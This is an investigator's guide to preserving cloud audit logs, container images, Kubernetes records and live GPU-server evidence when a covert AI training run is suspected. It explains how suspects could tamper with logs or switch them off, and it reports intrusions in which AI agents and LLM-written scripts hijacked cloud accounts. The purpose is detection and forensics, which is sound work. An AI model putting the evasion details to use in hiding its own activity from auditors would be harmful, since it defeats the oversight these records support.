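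Some AWS customers have a longer record in CloudTrail Lake, a searchable store whose contents nobody can alter. Under a pricing plan from AWS (2023), it keeps records for one year, which customers can pay to extend to ten. AWS closed the service to new customers on 31 May 2026, although existing customers can still use it (*CloudTrail Lake availability change*). If the research account in the example was a new customer in August 2026, it could not have set up a store of its own. But a university that already had an organisation-wide store would capture events from new accounts too, so investigators should ask its central IT department before they give up on the early entries. AWS recommends moving the data to CloudWatch, another of its services. The transfer omits anything from before 2023, so in an older case investigators should also check the original store.

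Specialist GPU clouds, which rent out little besides AI servers, have no common standard for logging. Some rent capacity through Kubernetes, a container management system that keeps its own logs, while others hand over whole machines and see little of what happens inside them. Investigators should ask each provider what it recorded and how long it keeps those records. Retention periods can be much shorter than 90 days, even at general-purpose clouds. Yandex Cloud's *Quotas and limits* lists a maximum of 31 days for its logging service but notes that deletion may happen later, so logs that should already have expired are still worth requesting.

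### What is left of the example run

On 5 December, a 90-day history reaches back to 6 September. The run began on 2 September, so the first four days are gone. Those days matter most because they contained the requests that started the servers, set up the storage and granted the permissions. Unless a crash forced somebody to replace a server, the remaining history may show little except the shutdown on 21 September. Another week's delay would erase seven more days, and by 21 December the record of the shutdown would be gone too.

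If the customer had used Google Cloud, the basic record of the run would last until October 2027. With 30-day retention, the last data-access log entry from the run would have expired in October 2026, more than six weeks before the discovery. Azure sign-in records would also have expired by then, even with a paid licence.

Investigators can reconstruct much of the missing start from other records. The invoice shows the first day of GPU use, and sometimes the hour. The shutdown entry lists the servers' identification numbers, which the provider can look for in its own systems. Storage areas and user accounts that still exist show when they were created, and surviving checkpoint files show when they were last changed. The quota request shows when somebody first wanted 64 GPUs, and the university's sign-in logs may show who was at work that day. None of these records shows which identity started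 the servers, so an investigator would have to infer it from the permissions, and a defence lawyer could reasonably challenge that inference. The provider may also have kept internal copies of the log for longer than customers can see.

### Preserving the logs

An organisation investigating its own account can stop automatic deletion at once, without waiting for a preservation request. Many customers set rules that delete stored files after a fixed number of days. The investigator should suspend those rules and lengthen any adjustable retention periods. Nobody can extend AWS's 90-day history, so the investigator has to export it.

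The console exports up to 200,000 events in one file and splits larger exports. The investigator should repeat the export for every account and Region and choose the full machine-readable format, because a spreadsheet drops fields. Search filters are risky at this stage because they leave out entries that may later prove important. For the chain of custody, the investigator should record who ran the export, when, and with what settings, along with a hash of each file.

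An investigator should run AWS's checking tool on a trail's log files and save its output before copying or moving them. According to AWS's documentation, the tool needs an online connection and works only on files in their original location, not on a local disk.

The copies belong in write-once storage, which keeps files from being changed or deleted before a set date. AWS calls its version Object Lock, and Google Cloud and Azure have equivalents. Object Lock's weaker mode still lets users with special permission delete files, but in its stricter mode nobody can, including the account's owner. The stricter mode suits evidence, but the investigator should choose the date carefully, because a mistake could mean paying for the storage for years.

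A legal hold has no end date and can be either a lawyer's instruction to staff not to destroy anything or a setting on a stored file that blocks deletion until somebody removes the setting. A case needs both, since an instruction to staff does not stop an automatic deletion rule. Anyone with the right permission can remove the setting, so combining it with a fixed retention date is sensible.

Even in the strict mode, AWS deletes locked files after somebody closes the account that holds them. The evidence therefore needs to be in an account the suspect cannot enter, encrypted with keys the suspect cannot reach. Recorded Future (2026), a threat-intelligence company, reports that intruders use stolen cloud accounts to rotate or destroy encryption keys. If the key to the log copies is in the suspect's account, destroying that key makes every copy unreadable. AWS waits 7 to 30 days before it deletes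 a key, so investigators have a short time to cancel the deletion.

Finally, the notes should say which clock each record uses. CloudTrail records times in UTC, while witnesses, door-entry systems and university logs usually use local time. If a researcher in London started the servers at half past midnight on 2 September, CloudTrail would show 23:30 on 1 September, because Britain was on summer time. British clocks went back on 25 October, before the discovery, so an investigator who applied December's offset to September's events would be an hour out. The evidence should keep the original timestamps, with any conversion in a separate column.

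### How chained hashes expose tampering

A trail's log files sit in storage that the customer controls, and the customer may be the suspect. AWS can therefore deliver digest files for checking the log files. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, CloudTrail writes a digest file every hour with the name and hash of each log file from the past hour. It signs the digest file with a private key that AWS keeps, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Each digest file also contains the hash and signature of the previous one, which links them in a chain.

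If log files A, B and C each cover one of three consecutive hours, in that order, and the suspect started the GPU servers in the second hour, log B contains the evidence.

- Digest 1 contains the hash of log A.
- Digest 2 contains the hash of log B, and the hash and signature of digest 1.
- Digest 3 contains the hash of log C, and the hash and signature of digest 2.

AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation* lists what each signature covers. For the second hour:

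signature 2 = Sign(end time of digest 2, its storage path, hash of digest 2, signature 1)

A suspect who controls the storage could try several things:

| Tampering | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Edit log B | Its hash no longer matches the one in digest 2 |
| Delete log B | Digest 2 lists a file that is missing |
| Edit log B and put the new hash in digest 2 | The signature on digest 2 fails |
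| Delete log B and digest 2 | Digest 3 refers to a file that is missing |
| Delete log C and digest 3 | Nothing at first; digest 4 exposes the gap an hour later |

The last row is the weak point of any chain because no later link refers to the newest one yet. If logging continues, this weakness lasts an hour. If the suspect deletes the latest files and also stops logging, the chain ends early, and the investigator needs another record to show that it once went further.

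The digest chain can also show that no log files are missing. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* explains that CloudTrail delivers a digest file even for an hour with no activity. An empty digest file is therefore evidence that there were no log files to deliver. Without a digest file, an hour with no logs is unexplained.

AWS stores each digest file's signature in the file's storage metadata, which an ordinary download may omit. This does little harm for older files, because the next digest file repeats the signature, but the investigator has to save the newest file's metadata separately. The signature also covers the file's path, so the notes should record each file's original path.

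The tool checks only log files that a valid digest file lists. In one of AWS's sample reports, 22 of 23 digest files are valid, one has a bad signature, and the last line gives 63 of 63 log files as valid. That total leaves out whatever logs the bad digest file covered, so a witness would be wrong to tell a court that all the logs had passed.

A broken chain of digest files doesn't prove tampering. Wrong storage permissions or a service fault can delay the files, and the chain can look broken for a while when AWS then delivers them out of order. Someone may also have moved a file while tidying up. The investigator should check the trail's record of delivery errors before accusing anyone.

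Validation may also have been off at the time. AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail* says that it is on by default for new trails that customers create in the web console, but customers who use the command line have to turn it on. Validation protects log files only after delivery and cannot show that the log was complete. If the customer never switched on data-access logging, even a log that passes validation will contain no trace of 13,325 checkpoint files.

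### When suspects switch logging off

Stopping a trail requires a request to AWS, which CloudTrail records in an entry called StopLogging. AWS then delivers a final digest file that can cover the remaining log files up to and including that entry. If somebody restarts logging later, the first new digest file has blank fields for the previous digest file's details. Investigators can therefore identify where the gap begins and ends, even if they cannot recover what happened in between.

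Investigators can often recover some records even after a suspect turns logging off. On AWS, stopping a CloudTrail trail does not affect the 90-day event history, which continues to record changes to servers and permissions. On Google Cloud, the basic audit log continues even if the customer disables the logging service's API. Turning off all the logging that the provider allows therefore mainly stops optional records, such as those of file access, and long-term copies.

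In the example case, this would still have worked quite well. If the suspect stopped the trail on 2 September, the StopLogging entry dropped out of the 90-day history at the start of December, a few days before the discovery. The trail's last log file should contain another copy, but only if the suspect did not tamper with the storage.

Suspects can disable other services too. Datadog Security Labs advises defenders to look for DisableAWSServiceAccess, a request that cuts an AWS service off from an organisation's accounts. Some intruders only check whether a log is on. Before using a victim's AI models in November 2025, one group asked AWS whether the account recorded requests to those models and found that it did not, but CloudTrail logged the group's query.

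The significance of such an entry depends on its timing. Companies switch logs off to save money, and security tools routinely read logging settings, so the entry alone may be innocent. It is much harder to explain if the same identity started 64 GPUs ten minutes after stopping the trail. If nobody ever switched on the optional logs, there is no act of disabling them to investigate.

### Reading the log of an intrusion

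Training runs rarely appear in court files, but security companies have published reconstructions, based on CloudTrail logs, of intrusions that involved AI. In November 2026, Elastic Security Labs' *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* traced one such intrusion across eight AWS identities and four accounts over 16 days. The intrusion involved CyberStrikeAI, which automates hacking with a team of AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026).

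The burst in the title averages one request about every 2.5 milliseconds, which is too fast for a person to type, so software sent the requests. The speed doesn't show that an AI system chose them, because an ordinary script can send dozens of requests in parallel. One of Elastic's standard detection rules has a far lower threshold. It flags any identity that uses AWS's command-line tool to make more than five different requests for information about an account within ten seconds. Elastic rates these alerts as low severity, which seems right, since an administrator's inventory script could easily trigger one.

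The default history covers all sixteen days. The four accounts are more of a problem because each search covers only one account and one Region. If all four accounts could use 17 Regions, an investigator without a trail would have to run 4 × 17 = 68 searches and merge the results.

A second case is closer to covert training. In *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, Brucato and Clark (2026), of the security company Sysdig, reconstruct an attack on an AWS customer on 28 November 2025. The intruders found working credentials in publicly readable storage. The credentials let them change the code of an existing automated function that had administrator powers. On their third attempt, they used the function to create a new access key for an administrator, eight minutes after stealing the credentials.

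The intruders then turned to the hosted AI models and, after that, to GPUs. They tried five times to start a server with eight H100s, and AWS refused each time for lack of capacity. They then started a server with eight older A100s, at $32.77 an hour, and shut it down after five minutes, which would have cost less than three dollars. The failed attempts are useful evidence because they show what the intruders wanted, which the bill would not.

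The intruders had also left a script in the victim's storage. It would have installed training software, fetched a checkpoint and started to train a 12-billion-weight model on eight GPUs. It was also written to download training code from an address that does not exist, which Brucato and Clark take as a sign that a language model wrote the script. They leave open whether the intruders meant to train a model or sell access to the server. That caution is justified, because the log proves that somebody started a GPU server and the script shows a plan to train, but neither shows that any training happened.

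The intruders were hard to follow through the log because they changed their network address with every request and used 19 identities. Five were users, and the rest were sessions of six roles, which are sets of permissions that an identity can take on temporarily. When somebody takes on a role, CloudTrail records who asked and the ID of the temporary key that AWS issued. Later requests made with that key carry the same ID, so an investigator can trace a chain of roles back to the first stolen credential without relying on addresses. The intruders also gave their sessions names such as "explore", "pwned" and "escalation", which would help a prosecutor prove intent.

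Brucato and Clark think the Serbian comments in the intruders' code probably point to the intruders' origin. They also think a language model wrote the code. If so, the comments are weaker evidence, because a model will write them in any language its user asks for. The intruders had collected the victim's CloudTrail events, so responders should assume that a suspect who still has access can watch them work, and should use an identity and an account that the suspect cannot see.

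### Hijacked accounts

Criminals have made a business of running AI models on other people's cloud accounts, a practice known as LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the cost to victims at hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent bills and describes underground markets for the credentials. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) reports that, according to Google, hackers linked to China have also run AI inside clouds they had broken into. This gave them free computing power and made outsiders less likely to notice.

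The theft can happen quickly. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes an experiment with decoy servers that offered fake AWS credentials and raised an alarm when anybody used them. Over six days, one operator took 53 sets of credentials and tried each on Amazon's cheapest hosted language model within ten seconds. In requests to the decoy servers, the operator posed as well-known AI companies' web crawlers. CloudTrail also records the name a visitor's software gives for itself, but investigators should give it little weight because the visitor can enter anything there.

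In most LLMjacking, criminals send questions to a finished model rather than train one, so the log shows requests to a hosted service and no GPU servers. If they use the answers to train another model, which is called distillation, the training run happens elsewhere, but the victim's log may hold the only record of where the training data came from.

Hijacking also gives suspects a defence. An audit log identifies only the credential behind a request, so the owner of the research account in the example could claim that the credential was stolen. Investigators can test the claim by comparing the requests with the owner's usual addresses, hours and devices, and by searching public code and storage for leaked keys. The quota request also helps test it, because a thief who tries a stolen key within ten seconds is unlikely to have spent days corresponding with the provider's support staff about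 64 GPUs.

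## How should containers, package lists and training code be preserved?

Cloud logs can show that somebody started 64 GPUs, but not which program ran on them. To identify the program, investigators need the container image, its startup settings and the training code. The image is the easiest to copy but often the least informative, because many developers start from a public image and keep their own code elsewhere.

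### How hashes identify an image

A container image consists of layers. Each layer is an archive of the files that one step of the build added or changed, and the container software stacks the layers so that they work like a single disk. A developer might start with a Linux layer, add PyTorch (a widely used library for training models) in a second layer, and put their own script in a third.

Deleting a file in a later step only hides it. If the developer copied in a dataset password at the second step and deleted it at the third, the password is still in the second layer. Investigators should therefore search each layer separately.

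Every image has an image manifest, which is unrelated to a package manifest. OCI, the body that defines the common image format, specifies that this file lists the hash and size of each layer and of a configuration file with the default settings. The manifest also has its own hash. Quarkslab's *Digging into the OCI image specification* explains that this hash depends on all the hashes inside the manifest, so it identifies the whole image.

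Here is a small example, with invented and shortened hashes:

| Object | Hash | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Image manifest | e41b… | The four hashes below |
| Configuration file | 70c2… | Default settings |
| Layer 1 | 1f9a… | Linux |
| Layer 2 | 83d5… | PyTorch and other packages |
| Layer 3 | b60e… | The script train.py |

SHA-256, the usual hash function, produces the chain:

b60e… = SHA-256(archive containing train.py)

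e41b… = SHA-256(manifest listing 70c2…, 1f9a…, 83d5… and b60e…)

Changing one character of train.py changes the hash of layer 3. The manifest lists that hash, so the manifest's own hash changes too. An investigator who finds e41b… in a log can therefore download the image, even from an untrusted source, and recompute the hashes to confirm that it is the right one. The manifest has no separate hash for train.py, so the investigator has to extract the script and hash it to compare it with a copy on the suspect's laptop.

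A mismatch between the hashes of two container images proves much less than a match. Building an image twice from the same files usually gives two different hashes, because the archives also store the files' timestamps. When the hashes differ, investigators should compare the files one by one.

People usually refer to images by name and tag, such as "trainer:latest", and whoever controls the image can move the tag to a different image. Red Hat (2025) notes that container tools use the tag "latest" if the user gives neither a tag nor a hash, and Kubernetes does the same. Even a tag that looks like a version number can move. IBM's *Digests versus image tags* gives the example of "redis:3", a database image tag that pointed to version 3.2.10 and later to 3.2.11. An investigator who downloads "trainer:latest" in December may therefore get a program that did not exist in September. Google Cloud's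 *Container concepts* mentions that some image hosts can lock tags, but the investigator would have to check that the lock was on when the run started.

Investigators should copy a container image with a tool that preserves its manifest, configuration file and layers byte for byte. Docker's "export" command merges a container's files into a single archive and loses the layers, so nobody can check the result against the original manifest. If the image has versions for several processor types, investigators should also save the index that lists them, because a log may contain the index's hash instead of the manifest's.

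### What the image leaves out

A container image is read-only. When a program in a container creates or changes a file, the change goes into a writable layer that belongs to that container alone, and the container software deletes this layer along with the container. The layer may hold command histories, downloaded scripts and packages that somebody installed after the container started.

Large files are normally kept on mounted storage, a disk or shared file system that the container can use but that is not part of it. In the example case, the 4 TB of training data and the checkpoints would be there, so copying the image and the writable layer would not capture them. Training scripts are often there too, so that developers can edit them without rebuilding the image.

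The image's configuration file can contain environment variables, which are named settings that a program reads when it starts. OCI's sample shows only one, the list of folders to search for programs. The more revealing settings, such as the location of the data, the name of the run and the number of servers, usually come from the job definition. Passwords and access keys may be stored in separate Kubernetes objects called Secrets, and the job definition then gives only the Secrets' names. Investigators should save the Secrets too, but they may need separate legal authority to log in to another company's service with a key they find there.

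If the suspect used Nvidia's public PyTorch image and mounted everything else, a hash match shows only that they used the same software as thousands of other people.

### What Kubernetes deletes

Kubernetes decides which server runs each container and restarts containers that fail. It groups containers into pods, and a Job is an instruction to run one or more pods until a task is finished. Users submit Jobs to a central program called the API server. An agent called the kubelet runs the pods on each server.

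| Record | What it can show | How long it lasts by default |
|---|---|---|
| Events | When a pod got a server, fetched its image or failed | One hour |
| Container logs | Text that the program printed | Up to 50 MiB per container, until somebody deletes the pod |
| Pod records | Hash of the image; which server ran it | Until deletion of the pod or Job, or loss of the server |
| Finished Jobs | Command, settings, start and end times | No limit, unless somebody sets a timer |
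| API audit log | Who submitted or deleted the Job | Off unless an administrator turns it on |

The one-hour figure for events comes from *kube-apiserver*, Kubernetes' reference page for its API server. OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, keeps events for three hours. Older events are still worth looking for, because in Red Hat's *Events older than 3 hr are not getting purged automatically in RHOCP4*, a customer reported that events had outlived the limit, and Red Hat closed the report without a fix. A missing event proves little, since Kubernetes' *Events* describes events as "best-effort, supplemental data".

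Container logs are more useful, because training programs often print the model's error after every step. According to Kubernetes' *Logging Architecture*, the kubelet starts a new log file when the current one reaches 10 MiB and keeps five files per container. If each step in the example run processed four million tokens, the run took 250,000 steps, or one every 6.6 seconds. One 200-byte line per step would total 50 MB, which just fits into the five files. But the standard command for reading logs returns only the newest file, which would cover the last four days at most and could be almost empty. Investigators should instead copy the whole log folder from each server, normally /var/log/pods. Most of the older files are compressed, as Kubernetes' *KEP-2411* describes, so a plain text search would miss their contents.

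Crashes and evictions also destroy logs. When a container restarts, the kubelet keeps the logs of only one earlier copy, so a second crash can erase the record of the first. If Kubernetes evicts a pod, for example because the server is short of disk space, its logs are deleted too.

Finished Jobs can last much longer. The UK Ministry of Justice tells users of its cluster that a completed Job's pods stay until somebody removes them or a timer expires. Volcano, a batch job system for Kubernetes, also keeps its jobs indefinitely unless somebody sets a timer. When a timer expires, Kubernetes deletes the Job and its pods together. Kubernetes' *Automatic Cleanup for Finished Jobs* warns that extending an expired timer may not save the Job, even if the system accepts the request. Investigators should export the Job before they try to change its timer.

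An administrator has to set up the API audit log, and Datadog's *Logs for API server audits should be retained for 30 days* recommends keeping it for at least 30 days. In the example case, a log kept for only 30 days would no longer have included the Job's submission in early October, two months before the discovery. Google's managed Kubernetes service records changes to the cluster in the long-lasting Admin Activity log. On Amazon's service, customers have to turn on audit logging to get a log they can read.

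If the suspect in the example returned the GPU servers but left the rest of the cluster in place, the Job may still exist 75 days later, with its command and settings. The pod records will probably be gone, because Kubernetes normally removes pods whose server no longer exists. The investigator would then know the image's name and tag but not its hash, and would have to look for that in the image host's download records.

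### The order of collection

If the Job is still running, or has only just finished, administrators should not "drain" a server, a routine maintenance step that evicts its pods. Nor should investigators open a command line inside the container to look around, since this can change files and alert the suspect. They should collect the evidence in this order:

1. **Job definitions, pod records and events.** These are small and take seconds to export. The pod record supplies the image hash for step 5.
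2. **The API audit log.** It can show who submitted the Job and who opened a command line in a container, though not what they typed there.
3. **Container logs,** from every server that ran part of the Job.
4. **The writable layer,** along with any temporary storage that Kubernetes will delete with the pod.
5. **The image,** which investigators should download by hash and never by tag.
6. **The image host's access log,** which can show who uploaded the image as well as who downloaded it.

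The access log comes last because another organisation usually holds it, but investigators should send the preservation request on the first day. If the suspect controls the image host, the image should come first, since the suspect can delete it at any moment. The servers may still have copies of the image, but the kubelet deletes unused images when disk space runs low.

### Copying a running container

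Kubernetes can also save a running container and its memory as a container checkpoint, which is different from the checkpoints that a training program saves. An administrator sends a request to the kubelet, which passes it to the container software. That software calls CRIU, a tool that freezes the program and copies its state to disk.

The copy contains everything in the program's main memory, which can include the keys to encrypted storage, according to Kubernetes' *Kubelet Checkpoint API*. It also contains the files that have changed since the container started. Investigators can then examine the memory, open files and network connections with checkpointctl, a tool CRIU recommends for investigating security incidents.

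Kubernetes' *KEP-2008*, the design document for the feature, presents it as a way to study a suspicious container without alerting an attacker, but also describes several problems. CRIU inserts a small piece of its own code into the program while copying it, so investigators should record this in their notes in case a defence lawyer asks what they altered. The request times out after two minutes unless the administrator allows longer, and copying a training program's 500 GB of main memory to a disk that writes 2 GB a second would take 250 seconds. Kubernetes writes the copy to the server's own disk, so investigators should check the free space first, because a full disk could lead Kubernetes to evict pods, along with the logs they wanted.

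Using CRIU might also alert the suspect, because it has to stop the program while it copies the memory. Anyone watching the training graph could see a gap of several minutes.

GPUs are the biggest obstacle. In February 2024, when Kubernetes last revised the document, CRIU could save the state of AMD GPUs but not others, and containers that used InfiniBand, a fast network common in GPU clusters, could also fail. CRIU has since gained a plugin for Nvidia GPUs. But the eight servers in the example run exchange data at every step, so copies made at slightly different moments would be inconsistent with one another.

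Kubernetes' own support for checkpointing is still limited. Checkpointing of single containers has been in beta, and on by default, since version 1.30. In August 2026, version 1.37 added an experimental feature for checkpointing whole pods (Kubernetes, 2026), but the container software has to support it too. *KEP-5823* (2026) excludes GPUs, shared storage and coordinated copies of distributed training jobs from this first version. The feature is meant for faster start-up and recovery from failures, but a working group announced in January 2026 lists forensic use among its aims (Kubernetes, 2026).

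For now, investigators should not rely on a container checkpoint to capture a large training run. Checkpointing is more likely to work on the smaller containers that support the run, such as those that prepare data or upload the finished weights, because these often use no GPU.

### What package lists can show

A requirements file lists the packages the developer asked for, often without exact versions. A lock file gives the exact version of every package, usually with hashes that the installer checks before accepting a download. The list of installed packages comes from the container's files and is the best evidence of what was available to the program. Investigators can extract this list from the image without starting the container, but they should also check the writable layer, because start-up scripts often install more packages.

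Python's standard installer, pip, also stores a hash of nearly every file it installs. If a file no longer matches its hash, somebody has changed it since installation, perhaps to adapt a training library or disable its logging. A suspect could edit the stored hash too, so investigators should compare the file with the original package, which the lock file's hash identifies.

A software bill of materials is an inventory of a program's components in a standard format. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can also describe AI systems, including their models and datasets. Someone training a model in secret has little reason to write an accurate inventory, but some container image hosts scan every upload and make their own, which may survive after the developer deletes the image.

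Package versions help date a container image. If the newest package in the image was released on 28 August 2026, nobody could have finished the image before then, whatever creation date it carries. Download records may narrow the date further. Many universities and companies run their own copy of a package host such as PyPI, and the copy's logs, unlike PyPI's, may show which machine downloaded each package.

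The packages can also suggest whether the container was for training a model or for serving one, which means answering users' requests with a finished model. The image in the example case might contain these:

| Package | Main use | Suggests |
|---|---|---|
| torch | Training and running models | Either |
| transformers | Loading, running and fine-tuning language models | Either |
| datasets | Loading and preparing datasets | Training, weakly |
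| deepspeed | Spreading a training run over many GPUs | Training, though it can also serve models |
| wandb | Sending measurements to an experiment tracker | Training |
| vllm | Serving language models quickly | Serving, though some training methods use it to generate text |

Finding deepspeed, datasets and wandb installed together suggests training on several GPUs but does not prove it, because an installed package may never have run. Public container images include packages for many purposes, and installing one package often installs dozens of others. For the same reasons, a supplier who claims the export rule's exemption could not prove that claim by showing that a recommender package was installed.

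Better evidence of use is a job command that starts deepspeed, a script that loads it, or lines in the container log that only deepspeed prints. A compiled copy of a package's code does not prove that the package was used. Python normally saves one when a program first loads the package, but pip also creates compiled copies during installation by default. Another popular installer, uv, does not, so a compiled copy is stronger evidence of use if the developer used uv.

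### Code history, experiment trackers and job schedulers

Most developers keep their code in Git, a program that stores every version they choose to save. Staeves and colleagues include these version histories in their catalogue because the histories show what a system looked like at a given time and how it changed. Each saved version, or commit, contains the hash of the previous one, much as each AWS digest file does.

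The protection is weaker than AWS's, though. Git takes the author's name and the date from the developer's own computer, and commits need no signature, so a suspect can rebuild the entire history with false dates. If the developer uploaded the code to a hosting service such as GitHub, the service's record of when it received each version is much harder to fake.

Investigators should copy the developer's whole project folder, because Git's "clone" command leaves out uncommitted changes and the local record of abandoned versions. By default, Git's clean-up can remove that record's entries for abandoned versions after 30 days and its other entries after 90. In the example case, an abandoned version of the training script from September may already be gone, although Git cleans up only when somebody uses it.

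The code that ran may also differ from any saved version, because developers often edit a script and start it without saving a commit. An experiment tracker, the kind of service that developers use to follow a run from a browser, can fill this gap. Weights & Biases, the service behind the wandb package, normally stores:

- the loss curve, which is a graph of the model's error during training
- the settings and the command that started the run
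- the user name and the name of the machine
- the package list
- the current Git commit, with a copy of any changes since

This may be the most informative record of the whole run for an investigator. The tracking company holds it, so it remains available after the servers are returned. But the account's owner can delete it, so the company should get a preservation request as early as the cloud provider does. If developers run the tracker offline or on their own server, the records may be in a folder next to the training code, often named "wandb".

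The figures in a tracker come from the developer's program, which could send invented numbers or give the run a harmless name. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that tools of this kind store logs and measurements as operational data, without the custody records that evidence needs. Investigators should therefore compute their own hashes of the exported records and ask the company that runs the tracker for information the developer did not supply, such as login addresses and the time each measurement arrived. Some trackers also store a hash of every model file the developer uploads or registers, which could link the run to weights found later on a memory stick.

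Many research clusters use a job scheduler called Slurm to share machines among users. Its accounting database records who submitted each job, which project account it was charged to, when it started and ended, and how many GPUs it received. By default, finished jobs disappear from the list of current jobs after about five minutes, but the database keeps them indefinitely unless an administrator sets a limit. The database stores the script that started each job only if an administrator has turned on that option.

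In the example case, a Slurm entry for 64 GPUs over 19 days would connect the run to a user account, though not necessarily to the account's owner. If the Slurm database was on one of the rented servers, the entry probably disappeared when the customer returned the servers. A university or cloud provider that ran the scheduler itself should still have it.

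## How is a running GPU server captured without destroying evidence?

Suppose instead that a university's security team notices the example run on its tenth day, Friday 11 September, while all 64 GPUs are still working. Much of the evidence that investigators would lack in December still exists, including the program in memory, the files on the servers' local disks and any keys to encrypted storage. The team could destroy most of it within a minute by shutting down the servers, which is the obvious way to end the run but erases both the memory and the local disks.

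The calculations below assume eight typical H100 servers, each with eight GPUs, 2 TB of main memory and 30 TB of local disk.

### Who may act, and who should not know yet

Before anyone logs in, the team needs to know its legal authority to do so. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence's *Best Practices for Digital Evidence Acquisition, Preservation, and Analysis* divides cloud collections into those where people collect their own data, those made with consent, and those made under a legal order such as a warrant. The university can probably rely on owning the account, but its lawyers should confirm that the research contract doesn't give the data to someone else. Police who have a warrant for the researcher's laptop need separate authority for the cloud account, even if the laptop is logged in to it.

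In the United States, a court may treat university staff who act on police instructions as agents of the state, in which case they may need a warrant. The lawyers should therefore settle who is in charge before the police suggest anything.

SWGDE advises investigators to consider sending the cloud provider a preservation request before approaching the organisation that holds the account, because the approach could expose the investigation. Under US law, the power to make this request belongs to government agencies, so a university acting alone would send a litigation-hold request instead. A preservation request covers only existing data, so the agency may have to send another for each later period of the run.

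Until the copies are safe, the team should tell as few people as possible, and should not tell the account's owner, anyone else on the project, or any administrator who might have approved the GPUs. Many leaks are automatic. Some providers notify the customer when they receive a legal demand, though US prosecutors can ask a court to forbid this, and support tickets and security warnings often go to the account's registered contacts. The team should also avoid any email or chat system that the suspect can read. The team can speak to the owner afterwards, who may turn out to be the victim of a stolen password and a useful witness.

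### Stopping automatic deletion

This comes before any decision about the run, because the team can do it from outside the servers and reverse it later.

Many training programs keep only their latest checkpoints. If this one keeps 40 and saves every 133.5 minutes, they cover about 3.7 days, and each new save deletes the oldest. Changing the number kept would mean altering the suspect's program, so it is better to turn on versioning for the storage bucket (the container for files in a provider's object storage). When a program deletes or overwrites a file in a versioned bucket, the provider hides the old version but keeps it. Versioning doesn't recover files deleted before it was turned on, and AWS advises customers to allow 15 minutes for it to take effect.

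Google Cloud's buckets have a separate "soft delete" feature, which keeps deleted files for seven days by default. Here the program would have deleted its first checkpoint on about 5 September, so on 11 September the team could still recover all hundred or so deleted checkpoints. The oldest would start to expire within a day or two.

The team should suspend any rule that removes old versions and deny everyone on the project permission to delete a version permanently. It should still allow ordinary deletion, because the training program deletes old checkpoints and might crash if a deletion request failed.

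A fixed-term GPU booking ends on schedule, and some providers suspend an account when its research credits run out. To keep the servers running, the team should extend the booking, top up the credits and turn on the provider's protection against termination.

### Watch the run or stop it?

At two dollars per GPU-hour, the run costs $128 an hour, or $3,072 a day. Letting it finish would cost about $30,000 more and could give the suspect a completed model. Stopping it now would limit that harm, but the team would lose the chance to see who connects, from where, and where the weights go.

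Waiting for the next checkpoint is worth the money, since it is at most 133.5 minutes away and the wait would cost no more than $285. The team can use that time to get legal approval and take the first outside copies. Once the checkpoint is in storage, the team has a nearly current copy of the model without having touched the GPUs.

Watching a running server for days is harder to justify. It makes most sense in an export-control case, where the whole dispute may be over who the remote customer is and the chips' workload doesn't change from day to day. Even then, reading the contents of network traffic usually requires separate legal authority for interception, although obtaining the provider's flow records may not.

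The team should act immediately if the suspect starts deleting files, if a large transfer to an outside address begins, or if the system is hurting people. If a run is producing abusive images or being used to attack other computers, the team should cut its network connection at once, even if some evidence is lost.

### Cutting the network

The team can isolate the servers by changing the provider's firewall rules, without touching the machines. The rules should block the internet but let the eight servers reach one another and their storage, and leave the team a route for its own copies. If the servers lose contact with each other, the training program will crash and release its GPU memory. If they lose contact with storage, it may crash at the next save.

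On AWS, changing a server's security group can leave existing connections open, so an intruder who is already logged in may stay logged in. A network ACL, which filters traffic in and out of a whole subnet, cuts those connections immediately but doesn't affect traffic within the subnet. The server should be able to reach only the known storage bucket, since a program that can reach any bucket can send the model weights to someone else's.

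A suspect who has lost the network connection to the servers can still delete them from the provider's web console. The team therefore has to block the suspect's cloud identities in the same minute that the connection is cut, including any temporary keys the provider has already issued. The servers' own identity must still be able to write checkpoints.

Isolating the server will probably alert the suspect, because the graphs in an outside experiment tracker will stop updating. It could also trigger a script that wipes the disks when the server can't reach a certain address. Investigators can't reliably rule that out in advance, which is the best reason to protect the bucket and take the disk snapshots before isolating the server.

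### The order of capture

Times in the table assume that each server can send 2 GB a second to evidence storage and that all eight work in parallel.

| Step | Evidence | Amount | Time | What destroys it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Snapshots of network disks | Depends on the disks | Seconds to start | Deletion by the customer |
| 2 | Running programs, connections, mounted disks, clock settings | A few megabytes | Minutes | End of the program |
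| 3 | Main memory | 16 TB | 17 minutes | Shutdown |
| 4 | Scripts, settings, logs and container changes | Usually a few gigabytes | Minutes | Removal of the container; shutdown |
| 5 | GPU memory, if worth the risk | 5.1 TB | Perhaps 15 minutes | End of the program |
| 6 | Remaining files on local disks | Up to 240 TB | Up to 4 hours 10 minutes | Shutdown |

The team can end the training program after step 5 but should leave the servers on until step 6 is complete. Ending the program stops the harm without erasing the local disks. People in a hurry often confuse ending the program with shutting down the servers.

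Capturing main memory before GPU memory departs from a strict order of volatility. Main memory comes first because trying to copy GPU memory disturbs main memory and may crash the run.

### Main memory

Main memory can contain encryption keys, part of the latest checkpoint, passwords and the command that started the run. To copy it, an investigator with administrator rights runs a small program such as AVML, an open-source tool from Microsoft. The tool takes up some memory, so the investigator should note its version and start time. The copy should go straight to evidence storage, because writing it to a local disk could overwrite deleted files.

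Main memory keeps changing during the 17 minutes, so the copy mixes data from different moments, which examiners call smear. Smear can break the links between the system's internal records, but it matters less for keys and start-up commands, which seldom change during a run.

The copy of main memory can also help show which programs used the GPUs. *A step in a new direction* (Bowen, Case and colleagues, 2024) describes tools that find the Nvidia driver's records in such a copy. One of these records, GPU accounting, lists each process with its start and end times. It would be excellent evidence of a training run, but it is off by default in Nvidia's closed-source driver, and the researchers found no way to turn it on in the open-source one. They tested a gaming card with a 2023-era driver, so an examiner would have to check the tools on an H100 before relying on them.

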